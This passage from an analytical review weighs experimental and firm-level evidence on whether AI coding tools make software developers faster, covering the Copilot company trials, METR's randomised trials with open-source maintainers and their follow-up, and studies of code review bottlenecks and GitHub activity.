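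The Google task required more reading and more knowledge of the surrounding systems than the toy server did, and the measured benefit was much smaller. This is what we would expect if developers save less time when code takes longer to check, but the tools and participants also differed, so the comparison can't show what caused the smaller benefit. Paradis and colleagues think the difference in participants is the more likely explanation. They also suggest that engineers who code for more hours a day may benefit more because the tools require so much verifying and editing, but the trial was too small to confirm this.

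### Copilot at three companies

Few working developers spend their days on set tasks with ready-made tests. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses experiments with developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and a large, unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot before the rest. The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed per week.

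The table shows the estimated effect on developers who adopted the tool. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors, and the developer counts for each company are the initial ones, before Cui and colleagues excluded some developers.

| Experiment | Dates | Developers | Change in pull requests | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | 1,746 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
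| Accenture | July to December 2023 | 320 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | September to October 2023 | 3,054 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| All three combined | | 4,867 | +26% | +6% to +46% |

Only Microsoft's result is statistically significant by itself. The combined figure gives more weight to more precise estimates, so Microsoft's result counts for 64% of it and the manufacturer's for only 6%, even though the manufacturer had the most developers. The manufacturer's estimate was imprecise because every team had access within about six weeks, which left little time to compare teams with and without it.

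The estimates are also imprecise because many developers with access to Copilot did not use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but the company opened the tool to everyone in April because developers in the control group were asking for it. At all three companies, between 30% and 40% of developers never tried it.

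Cui and colleagues based their estimate on the effect of the random offer, because comparing users with non-users would have risked selection effects. Suppose an offer raises a group's output by 4%, and 40% of the group take up the tool because of it. If the offer does nothing for anyone else, the output of those who took it up must have risen by 10% (4% ÷ 40%). This method keeps the benefit of randomisation, but dividing by a small take-up rate also magnifies random noise.

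The estimate applies to people who accepted an invitation and used Copilot as they saw fit. Colleagues who ignored the invitation might have gained less, and the trials did not test what happens when managers require everyone to use the tool.

Cui and colleagues also analyzed the same data with a difference-in-differences comparison, which relies on when developers actually adopted Copilot and not just on the random offer. This gave a much smaller combined increase of 6%, with an interval of 3% to 10%. They consider the experimental estimate more credible because adopters and non-adopters might have followed different trends even without Copilot. At Accenture, the comparison gave the higher figure, 53% against 18% from the experiment. Still, the gap between the combined estimates of 6% and 26% is a good reason not to treat 26% as settled.

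Accenture abandoned another experiment after laying off 42% of the participants, and there were no data on who had used Copilot. With conservative assumptions about usage, Cui and colleagues estimated a 39% fall in pull requests, but the standard error was 37 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no effect or even a moderate gain. Because the data were poor, they left this experiment out of the main analysis and reported it in an appendix. Including it lowers the combined estimate to a 21% increase, with an interval of 2% to 41%.

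### What a pull request is worth

A count of pull requests gives a one-line correction the same weight as a major new feature. Developers at Microsoft completed fewer than one a week on average before the experiment, yet the data include a week in which one developer had 892. Cui and colleagues argue that the typical size of a pull request within a company probably stays fairly stable. That is reasonable for an assistant that completes lines and functions, but a tool that makes it easy to produce many small changes could raise the count without producing more useful software.

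The evidence on quality is thin. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a given pull request rose by about 10% among developers who used Copilot, which is mildly encouraging. The number of review comments and the time until a change was merged did not change significantly, but those estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large increase in reviewers' work.

The results at Accenture are more worrying. Developers compiled their code 92% more often, but the share of attempts that succeeded fell by 17%. Cui and colleagues suggest that some developers may have been accepting suggestions and compiling to see whether they worked. This may be harmless, since a failed build often wastes only a few minutes and the compiler catches some mistakes. But code that compiles can still be wrong, and developers who rely on trial and error may understand less of what they submit.

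### How the results compare

The main results of these trials are in different units. Peng and colleagues measured a fall in time per task, and Cui and colleagues measured a rise in the number of tasks completed. Someone who needs 55.8% less time per task can finish 126% more tasks in the same time. By the same conversion, the 21% time saving at Google is a 27% increase in output, almost identical to the 26% that Cui and colleagues found.

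*Vibe Coding* notes that every later study of a broader population found a smaller benefit than the toy-server experiment, and puts the estimate by Cui and colleagues at roughly half of the original. When both results are expressed as increases in output, it is about a fifth. Both trials could still be right. If writing code took up 37% of a developer's working time, and Copilot cut that time by 55.8% while changing nothing else, total output would rise by 26%. Harder tasks and more demanding codebases probably also explain part of the difference.

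*Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies that found an average productivity gain of 0.33 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.58. If productivity follows a bell curve, a typical developer with AI would outperform about 63% of developers without it. This fits the pattern of moderate gains, but the average is hard to interpret because studies measure productivity in such different ways. Wittig and colleagues decided against pooling results for that reason.

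Many of the researchers worked for companies with an interest in the outcome. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot. Three of the four people who ran the toy-server experiment worked for Microsoft or GitHub, as did two of the six who analysed the company trials. Another two of those six, both at MIT, had funding from the university's generative AI initiative. Everyone who worked on the Google trial was a Google employee, and they acknowledge that they could not fully remove the risk of bias in evaluating their own team's tools.

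These interests probably affected the choice of task more than the measurements. A computer recorded when the toy server passed its tests, and nobody at GitHub could easily have changed that result. But the task, a small new program with a complete set of tests, was likely to make the tool look good. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, reports that the three companies designed and ran their own experiments and that the researchers analysed the data. The researchers registered the study only after the experiments had taken place, so there is no public record that they had chosen pull requests as the main outcome beforehand.

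Microsoft is the only one of the three companies that sells the tool. When its data are left out, the other two experiments in the main analysis give a combined increase of 24%, close to the original estimate, but the interval widens to between −10% and 57%. Microsoft's data therefore do little to inflate the estimate, but without them the evidence for any increase is weak.

### Fable 5 against Opus 4.6

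*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot study METR published in November 2026, used much stronger models. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. The Fable 5 group needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

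Everyone in the pilot used AI, so it can't show whether either model was better than none. For the strong form to hold for Fable 5 on this task, people without AI would have to reach the Opus 4.6 group's final result in less than 4.4 hours. Opus 4.6 would therefore have to slow its users to about 55% of their speed without AI, or lower.

That would be a far larger loss than the 19% slowdown in METR's 2025 trial. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down by 19%, those using Fable 5 would still work about 1.5 times as fast as people without AI. This is only an illustration, because the 2025 trial involved different people, tasks and tools. But it makes the strong form of the claim look unlikely for Fable 5 on this kind of work.

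The result also depends on METR's choice to count active human time, which leaves out periods when the model is running and the person can do something else. That choice makes sense if people use those periods productively. The goal was also easy to measure, because anyone can time a script, although someone still has to check that the faster version trains the model properly. Tasks without such a clear measure of success would require more checking, so a better model might save less time on them.

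METR had good reason to look for designs that do not require people to give up AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that a growing number of developers declined to join a later METR trial because they did not want to work without it. This probably made the tools look less useful than they were, since the developers who expected to gain the most had the strongest reason to decline. Comparing two models avoids that problem but does not compare working with AI to working without it, which matters most for the strong form of the claim.

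### What remains of each reading

The toy-server experiment is a firmer refutation than Sanfilippo's scripts of the claim that LLMs are always worse than useless for writing code. The researchers timed the programmers and assigned them to groups at random, which rules out the objection that a programmer misjudged the time saved.

The company trials make the average reading harder to defend but don't refute it. If a pull request used to take a developer ten hours, completing 26% more of them in the same time cuts that to just under eight. Assuming the pull requests are equally useful, Copilot does net harm only if each one requires more than about two extra hours of other people's time and later repairs. At the lower end of the confidence interval, where output rises by 6%, that threshold falls to about half an hour.

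Half an hour is a small gain if reviewers struggle with the code or a serious fault reaches customers. The experiments lasted between two and eight months and collected little information about such problems, so a defender of the average reading can still appeal to them. But none of the trials found a statistically significant loss of speed or output, so the defender's case has to rest on lower quality and on work that falls to other people.

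These studies provide little evidence against the expert-maintenance reading. The freelancers wrote a new program, and the Google engineers changed code they had never seen, so neither group knew the code well enough to change it quickly by hand, as an expert could. Developers in the company trials presumably did plenty of maintenance, but Cui and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the gains came mainly from recent hires and people in junior roles. At Microsoft, the only company where they could compare the groups, 82% of newer employees adopted Copilot, compared with 72% of longer-serving employees.

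Small gains for senior developers would fit the view that expertise leaves less time to save, but they would not show that the tools slow experts down. On the other hand, Paradis and colleagues suggest from the Google trial that senior engineers may benefit more, though this has almost no statistical support (p = .706). A proper test requires experienced developers to work on real tasks in codebases they already know well.

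## METR's trials with experienced open-source developers

METR ran a trial of this kind in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 developers took 19% longer to finish tasks on their own projects when they could use AI. This is the best experimental support for the strong form of the claim. A follow-up that METR began in August 2025, with newer tools, suggested that AI made developers faster, but METR considers those figures unreliable.

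### How the first trial worked

The developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects, such as scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and GHC (a compiler for the Haskell language). On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (recorded changes) to it. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. Most of the projects had strict standards for contributions.

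Each developer listed real tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR asked them to split large jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not appear more productive by splitting the same work into more pull requests, as developers could in the company trials.

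When AI was allowed, as decided by coin flip, the developer could use any AI tool, or none if it seemed unlikely to help. Otherwise, the developer could not use generative AI. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat window and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models available. METR gave them basic training in Cursor and paid them $150 an hour. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked on each task, including any fixes after code review. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The average task took two hours.

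Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI with this equation:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time the task took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI. The variable AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and ε is the remaining random variation. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

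The equation includes the forecast because tasks vary in difficulty, and chance gave the AI group slightly harder ones. Developers had expected those tasks to take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the rest. Comparing average times without adjusting for this difference gives a slowdown of 34%.

### Slower, but convinced they were faster

The confidence interval for the 19% slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues estimate that three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

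Before starting, the developers had expected the opposite, forecasting that AI would cut their time by 24% on average. After the study, they still believed that it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts also wrongly predicted that AI would save time. When METR described the experiment to them, 34 economists predicted an average saving of 39%, and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

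However, the developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, and they had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected it to save the most time, and the less time they expected to save, the more it slowed them down. They still overestimated how much AI helped overall.

This overestimate may explain why the developers slowed down at all. If they had known the tool was slowing them down, they could have stopped using it and worked at their normal speed. The average reading of the claim is true only if users make this kind of mistake, and the trial shows that even experts can make it repeatedly on work they know well.

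The trial provides moderately strong evidence of a slowdown but only a rough idea of its size. It had only 16 participants, and several tasks by the same person provide less information than the same number of tasks by different people. Lijo reproduced METR's result from its public data, then recalculated the interval with a method suited to small groups, which repeats the estimate with each developer left out in turn. The new interval runs from −0.2% to +41.6%, so it just includes zero. Lijo also found that AI added 24% to the total hours, compared with 19% to the time for a typical task.

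It also cannot show how often AI helped, because developers did each task only once and nobody knows how long it would have taken under the other condition. Lijo calculates that AI could have saved time on between 3% and 82% of the tasks. AI may have slowed nearly all of them, or it may have sped up most and added hours to a few.

### Why AI might have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, using surveys, interviews, screen recordings and comparisons within the data. They found evidence for five, unclear or no evidence for ten, and evidence against six. They warn that the trial was too small to test each explanation properly, so the findings are only suggestive.

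Two of the five are the developers' over-optimism and how well they knew their projects. They lost more time on the kinds of task they had often done before and on tasks they could do from memory. One said that for the dedicated maintainer of a specialised part of a codebase, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me." By contrast, a developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points, such as when someone commits a change) for the first time estimated that AI had saved three hours. The expert-maintenance reading predicts this pattern.

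The size of the projects probably contributed too. Developers complained that the tools made strange changes in unrelated parts of the code, which they had to find and remove. Much of what the developers knew was also unwritten. One explained that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving backwards compatibility, but the model had no access to that information.

The fifth explanation is that the tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. A 44% success rate would easily save time in Lefkowitz's 45-minute example, but an accepted suggestion did not necessarily finish the task. All of these developers reported having to modify generated code, and 56% said they often made major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything and writing the solution by hand.

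METR also labelled what developers were doing in 74 usable screen recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the model's output and 4% waiting for it, and they were idle somewhat more often.

Judging by these figures, checking seems to have been only part of the problem. If the recorded tasks had the same 19% slowdown, about 16% of the time spent on tasks with AI was extra (0.19 ÷ 1.19). Reviewing, cleaning up and waiting took 13% of the time on those tasks, and the tool presumably also saved some time on writing code. The rest of the extra time must have gone to other things, such as writing prompts, sitting idle, or testing and debugging code that the model got wrong.

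The table shows the ten explanations that Becker and colleagues could neither support nor rule out.

| Possible explanation | Reason to suspect it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The study led developers to overuse AI | Several said that it sometimes did | No clear difference between them and developers who used AI as usual |
| The tasks were unusual | They were shorter than normal and probably better defined | This could have helped either the AI or the experts |
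| AI led developers to do more than the task required | They wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast time (p = .16) | Those who noticed this effect had a smaller slowdown |
| Developers did the tasks in a biased order | They chose the order after the coin flip | Nobody reported favouring one kind of task |
| Heavy AI users stayed away | They would have had to give up AI on half the tasks | Nobody raised this during recruitment |
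| Developers traded speed for ease | Some found working with AI less effortful | Others noticed no difference |
| AI led to worse first drafts | Fixes after review took 15 minutes with AI and 9 without | The difference was not significant, and quality looked similar |
| Developers used the tools badly | Only 44% had used Cursor before | Those with experience of Cursor had a similar slowdown |
| The models were slow to respond | Some developers waited minutes for large changes | Waiting took only 4% of the time |
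| Cursor did not get the best out of the models | It had them generate little text per request | Earlier trials that found gains had the same limitation |

People who find the tools useful often attribute the slowdown to a lack of skill. The trial initially seemed to support this, since the only developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor was faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Including both developers changes the estimated effect for experienced users from a speedup of about 25% to roughly zero. Two people are too few to settle the question, but the trial offers little evidence that more practice would have removed the slowdown.

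### How well the result holds up

An unfamiliar editor is unlikely to have caused the slowdown, because developers who used similar editors for both kinds of task were still slowed by 24%. The developers also didn't misreport their times in a way that made AI look worse. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the reported times.

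Some developers left tasks unfinished, which would distort the comparison if they gave up on hard tasks more often when they couldn't use AI. Among developers who finished everything they had committed to, the slowdown was 21%. About 12% of tasks had not gone through code review by the end of the study, so Becker and colleagues had to estimate the time spent on later fixes. Even when they made extreme assumptions in either direction, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

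Paying developers by the hour gave them no reason to hurry, but this applied equally to tasks done with and without AI. Becker and colleagues decided against a bonus for each finished task because it might have encouraged developers to split up their work or lower their standards.

The result is hard to generalise, and Becker and colleagues list six conclusions that their evidence does not support. They do not claim that AI fails to speed up most software developers, or people in other fields. They also do not claim that future systems, better ways of using existing ones, or much more experience with them would fail to help in this setting, or that these developers were slower on every task. They think the same tools could help substantially with small new projects and unfamiliar codebases.

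In a post about how it presents its research, METR (2025) says it was particularly worried that people would take the result to mean AI tools are not useful in general. It had recently published evidence that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. The two findings are compatible, because a model can complete many tasks by itself and still slow down an expert who uses it.

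### A maintainer's experience

Domenic Denicola, who took part in the trial, is the only active maintainer of jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. Denicola worked through 19 tasks, nine of them with AI allowed, on weekends in March and April 2025 and recorded about 31 hours of work.

Two of the AI tasks went far over their estimates. Investigating slow tests took more than four hours instead of 30 minutes, and writing a large batch of tests took more than four hours instead of one. But estimates are often wrong without AI too. Denicola fixed one bug by hand in 6 minutes instead of 20, while another job took 90 minutes instead of 60. Denicola trusts the statistics more than any one task because only an average over many tasks can separate the tool's effect from ordinary misjudgement.

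Denicola lost time because Cursor's agent kept ignoring the conventions of the existing tests, though it had plenty to imitate, and adding needless comments. After he refined the instructions, it would produce three or four good tests in a row before going wrong again. These lapses matter in a million-line codebase that has to stay consistent, though they would hardly matter in a throwaway program.

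The models were also surprisingly bad at following web standards, which describe in great detail what a browser must do. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro added a constant that the relevant standard does not contain. Older features had such constants, and the model defended the addition by citing a broader "effective" standard. Catching a mistake like this takes someone who knows the standard well, and such a person could often have written the code directly.

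Denicola sometimes found repetitive jobs more enjoyable with AI, because getting the agent to do everything felt like a game, but doesn't think AI made those jobs faster. Denicola also doubts that inexperience with agents explains the slowdown, and thinks it is more promising to have several agents work on different tasks at once, so that it matters less if one gets stuck. The trial did not test this.

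### The follow-up

METR started its second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among open-source developers. According to METR (2026), the trial covered 57 developers, 143 codebases and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR again decided at random whether developers could use AI on each task.

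| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, which made them about 1.22 times as fast. METR writes this as "a speedup of −18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown because the minus sign refers to the change in time. The original group's estimate therefore went from 19% more time to 18% less, and the review *Vibe Coding* is wrong to say that the follow-up left it "essentially unchanged".

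Some enthusiasts made a different mistake by announcing that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post about the update, points out that METR did not say this. Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero, so neither result is statistically significant, and METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much the effect has changed.

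The new developers gained less than the returning ones, which is also odd. If large, mature codebases caused the original slowdown, the new developers should have gained more, because their projects were smaller and newer. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance, but the follow-up does not support the codebase explanation.

### Why METR thinks the follow-up understates the gains

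METR has several reasons to distrust the follow-up, and the main ones suggest that the true speedup was larger than the estimates.

The trial required developers to do about half of their tasks without AI. A growing number refused, and they were probably the ones with the most to gain from AI. One developer from the first trial wanted to help with the research but was torn about joining again, saying, "I really like using AI!"

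Developers who did join could still choose which tasks to submit. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Withholding even one such task can make a large difference. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each by hand, and AI cuts that time by 4%. The tenth takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and about 19.3 hours with AI, which is 49% less. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial measures a saving of only 4%. This is an extreme case. The 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. METR thinks only a minority of tasks and developers are missing, which limits the bias.

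Lower pay probably made both problems worse. METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial but offered only $50 in the second, so developers had less reason to agree to work without AI. The lower rate also makes the refusals weaker evidence that the tools had improved, although METR believes developers refused mainly because they expected more from AI.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI on it, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the hardest ones, the tasks they finished without AI would be unusually easy, which would make AI look less helpful than it was.

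Measuring the time also became harder. In early 2025, most developers worked with one agent and watched what it did. By the end of the year, some ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy. Suppose an agent takes an hour on a task, and the developer spends 15 minutes instructing it and checking the result and the other 45 on something else. The task has used 15 minutes of the developer's time, but they might report the full hour. METR says such reports are unreliable but doesn't say how far off they are or in which direction.

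Not every problem biases the estimate in a clear direction. Some developers said that the quality of their work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. The time saved understates AI's benefit if they did more with it and overstates the benefit if they did less.

METR therefore concludes that the follow-up's estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. It is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and trials that assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Assigning developers this way would stop them from withholding particular tasks but would probably make even more of them refuse to take part. Another option is to give everyone the same task, as METR did in its pilot comparing two Claude models.

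### Does refusing to work without AI show that it helps?

Developers' refusal to give up AI shows that they like it, but not that it makes them more productive. The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* contrasts the refusals with research suggesting that AI may be making developers worse, though its summary overstates the case by saying that METR "could not" repeat its study, since METR did collect data on hundreds of tasks. In the first trial, 69% of developers kept using Cursor after the study ended, although as a group they had been slower with AI. Some found the work less effortful, which is a real benefit but not a gain in speed. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May reported a median threefold gain in speed, but the first trial is a good reason to be cautious about such answers.

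The objection doesn't defeat METR's argument, though. The estimates will be too low if developers tend to withhold the tasks on which AI helps more, even if they don't know exactly how much it helps. The first trial suggests that developers can identify such tasks to some extent, because AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest time savings.

An independent reanalysis of the follow-up's public data found a similar pattern. Across all the developers, AI reduced the time per task by about 6%. On tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, the reduction was 12%, compared with 5% on the remaining tasks. Estimates for individual developers also varied, and the largest reduction was 25%.

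The reanalysis also included a rough attempt to correct for the missing data, assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped them about as much as it helped those near the top of the observed range. This gives an overall reduction of about 20%. The assumptions deliberately favour a high figure, so the result is better read as an illustration of how much selection could matter than as an estimate of the true effect.

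The difference between 12% and 5% is also weaker evidence than it looks. The analyst tried different cutoffs, chose the one-hour mark partly because it made the difference larger, and did not calculate confidence intervals. Still, both trials found that AI helps more where developers expect it to. This supports METR's view that its estimates are too low, but doesn't show by how much. Developers in the first trial were badly wrong about the size of the effect, and those who refused to take part in the second may have been too.

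### What the two trials support

The first trial makes it likely that early-2025 tools slowed down experts maintaining large codebases they knew well. This supports the expert-maintenance reading for those tools, although the evidence comes from 16 people and the interval narrowly excludes zero, or narrowly includes it on Lijo's calculation. The trial supports the average reading much less, because Becker and colleagues deliberately studied people with unusually deep knowledge of their projects, and even these people could have avoided much of the loss by using AI only where they expected it to help most.

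The follow-up doesn't confirm that later tools sped developers up, but it makes a slowdown as large as the original one unlikely. The upper limit of both its intervals is 9% more time with AI, and the known biases mostly make AI look worse than it was. The change between the trials is also hard to explain by chance. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it in the first trial, and 0.82 times as long for the returning developers in the second. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the ratio fell by 31%, with an interval of roughly 5% to 50%. This calculation is rough because six of the original developers did not return and the tasks were different.

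A good experiment therefore supports the claim that AI slows down expert maintainers for the tools of early 2025, but not for those of late 2025, and the models have improved considerably since then. METR's evidence would still be limited even if every developer had agreed to take part. *METR's developer productivity research* notes that both trials timed individual tasks by open-source contributors who largely manage their own work, not the work of teams inside companies.

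## What happens to software output when firms adopt the tools

A developer who finishes a task sooner does not necessarily help the firm finish more software, because colleagues still have to review, test and release the change. The company trials counted pull requests but did not track the work after that stage. Economists have since tracked it to finished features and released programs, using records from hundreds of firms and from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They found large increases in the amount of code and much smaller increases in finished software.

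### Records from 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyses data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for monitoring engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million work events by some 700,000 workers at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026. The events include code changes on GitHub, meetings in Google Calendar and updates in Jira, where teams list their work as "issues" and mark each one resolved when it is done. An "epic" is a group of issues that makes up a whole feature or project. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for confidential information but did not review its scientific content.

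The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could use a difference-in-differences design, comparing adopters with firms that had not adopted yet or never did. To support the parallel-trends assumption, they argue that the adoption date depends largely on how long a firm's security checks, legal approval and small pilots take, which should be mostly unrelated to how fast the firm is growing. That is plausible, though a firm might also buy the tools because it is planning a major development effort or because its projects are running late.

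After firms adopted coding assistants, lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. After they adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were significant. Yet resolved issues and epics rose only slightly, and those increases could be due to chance. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase in finished output of more than 12%.

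Counting resolved issues would miss a gain if firms were finishing the same number of issues but each was larger. To test this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average. Jellyfish suggests that developers may instead use the time they save for more testing, closer reviews and cleaning up old code. Some of that work would be valuable without producing more features, but for teams that list clean-up work in Jira, doing more of it would have raised the number of resolved issues.

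In November 2026, Chen and Stratton updated the paper with data up to August. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the new version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

| Outcome | Assistants, August version | Agents, August version | Agents, November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12%, not significant | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% | +35.7% |
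| Resolved issues | Small increase, not significant | Small increase, not significant, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The new estimate for resolved issues exceeds the August version's upper limit of 12%, so that figure is no longer a sound limit on how much agents raise a firm's output. The two versions don't necessarily conflict, because the new one covers a different set of firms and adds five months in which firms had newer models.

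Chen and Stratton also found no detectable effect on employment. For agents, the August estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce and of more than 13.8% in its engineers. They don't rule out a 10% fall in engineers, which would mean each remaining engineer produced 11% more if the firm's output held steady.

### More work for reviewers

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code and finished output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revisions, and reviewers wrote more comments. Woodruff reports that in the November version, the time from submitting a pull request to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the active review then took 58.5% longer. Comments per change rose by 38.6%.

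A longer wait for approval does not in itself reduce output. If approval takes three days instead of two, a firm can still finish the same number of changes each month, each a day later. Output falls when reviewing takes up hours that people would have spent on other work. Chen and Stratton's newer estimates suggest that this is happening, with labour spent on coding down by 22.7% and labour spent on review up by 43.4%.

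Reviewers could be busier because they receive more changes or because each change needs more work. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the August version, reviewers requested nearly twice as many revisions per pull request, while pull requests stayed about the same size. This suggests that drafts became worse as well as more numerous. Stricter rules could also explain part of the increase. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that the company began requiring senior approval for all generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Such a rule would lengthen reviews even of good code.

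Firms cannot easily solve the problem by assigning more people to review. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, so a firm's review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of its software. AI review tools have not solved the problem either. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted them, people still did most of the reviewing. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), also AI-generated, describes a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. They said AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it had as much trouble keeping up with pull requests as those who didn't. This is only a correlation, and teams with the longest queues may have been the most eager to try AI review.

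Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of those surveyed, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code those same agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI review and benefits from the impression that review is the problem, but the answers fit the Jellyfish records.

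Woodruff had previously argued that most teams respond to the extra code by approving it without much thought, but withdrew that claim after reading the new version. The slower reviews suggest that the typical firm reads more carefully, and Woodruff concludes that the bottleneck is a working safeguard. That is a reasonable reading, though, as Woodruff also says, firms willing to pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most.

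The long-run effect depends heavily on whether review speeds up too. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the years to 2031, software output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review stays as slow as it is now, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does.

### More than 100,000 developers on GitHub

Firm records cover a whole organisation, including people who never use the tools. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) instead follows individual developers, using public GitHub activity and Microsoft's internal data on Copilot use. It distinguishes three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises as they work, and autonomous agents that take a task and return a pull request.

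Developers chose when to adopt these tools, which creates a serious selection problem. People often try a new tool just before a burst of work, when they would have written more code anyway. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a non-adopter who was similarly active over the previous 12 weeks and had opened a pull request on the matching date. They took the non-adopter's activity from exactly one year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-adopters were probably using AI privately.

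The table shows the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Projects" is the number of repositories (separately stored codebases) someone contributed to, and a release is a version of a program packaged for users.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Supervised agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
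| Autonomous agents | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | – |
| Sum | +1,628% | +179% | +148% | +53% | +30% |

The last row gives the paper's headline results, usually rounded to 180% more coding activity, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. These cumulative figures add up separate estimates. The autocomplete users adopted Copilot in 2022 and the agent users adopted their tools in 2025, so nobody observed one group of developers going through all three stages. Autonomous agents have no figure for releases because they could not publish releases themselves.

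The percentages also give heavy weight to people who code very little. A developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% increase, the same as one who goes from 20 to 40. Among the most active quarter of developers, who averaged 20 to 25 commits a week, the effects on commits were 21% for autocomplete, 62% for supervised agents and 7% for autonomous agents. These add up to 90%, which is half the headline figure but still a large increase.

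Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI to see how much of the effect could be a burst of enthusiasm. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, were more active only briefly. For Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, the increase in commits settled at 23%. Docker may really make people more productive, so Demirer and colleagues treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias, far below the 109% for supervised agents. Initial enthusiasm also can't explain why early adopters of Claude Code became more active in November 2025, months after they started using it, when Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model.

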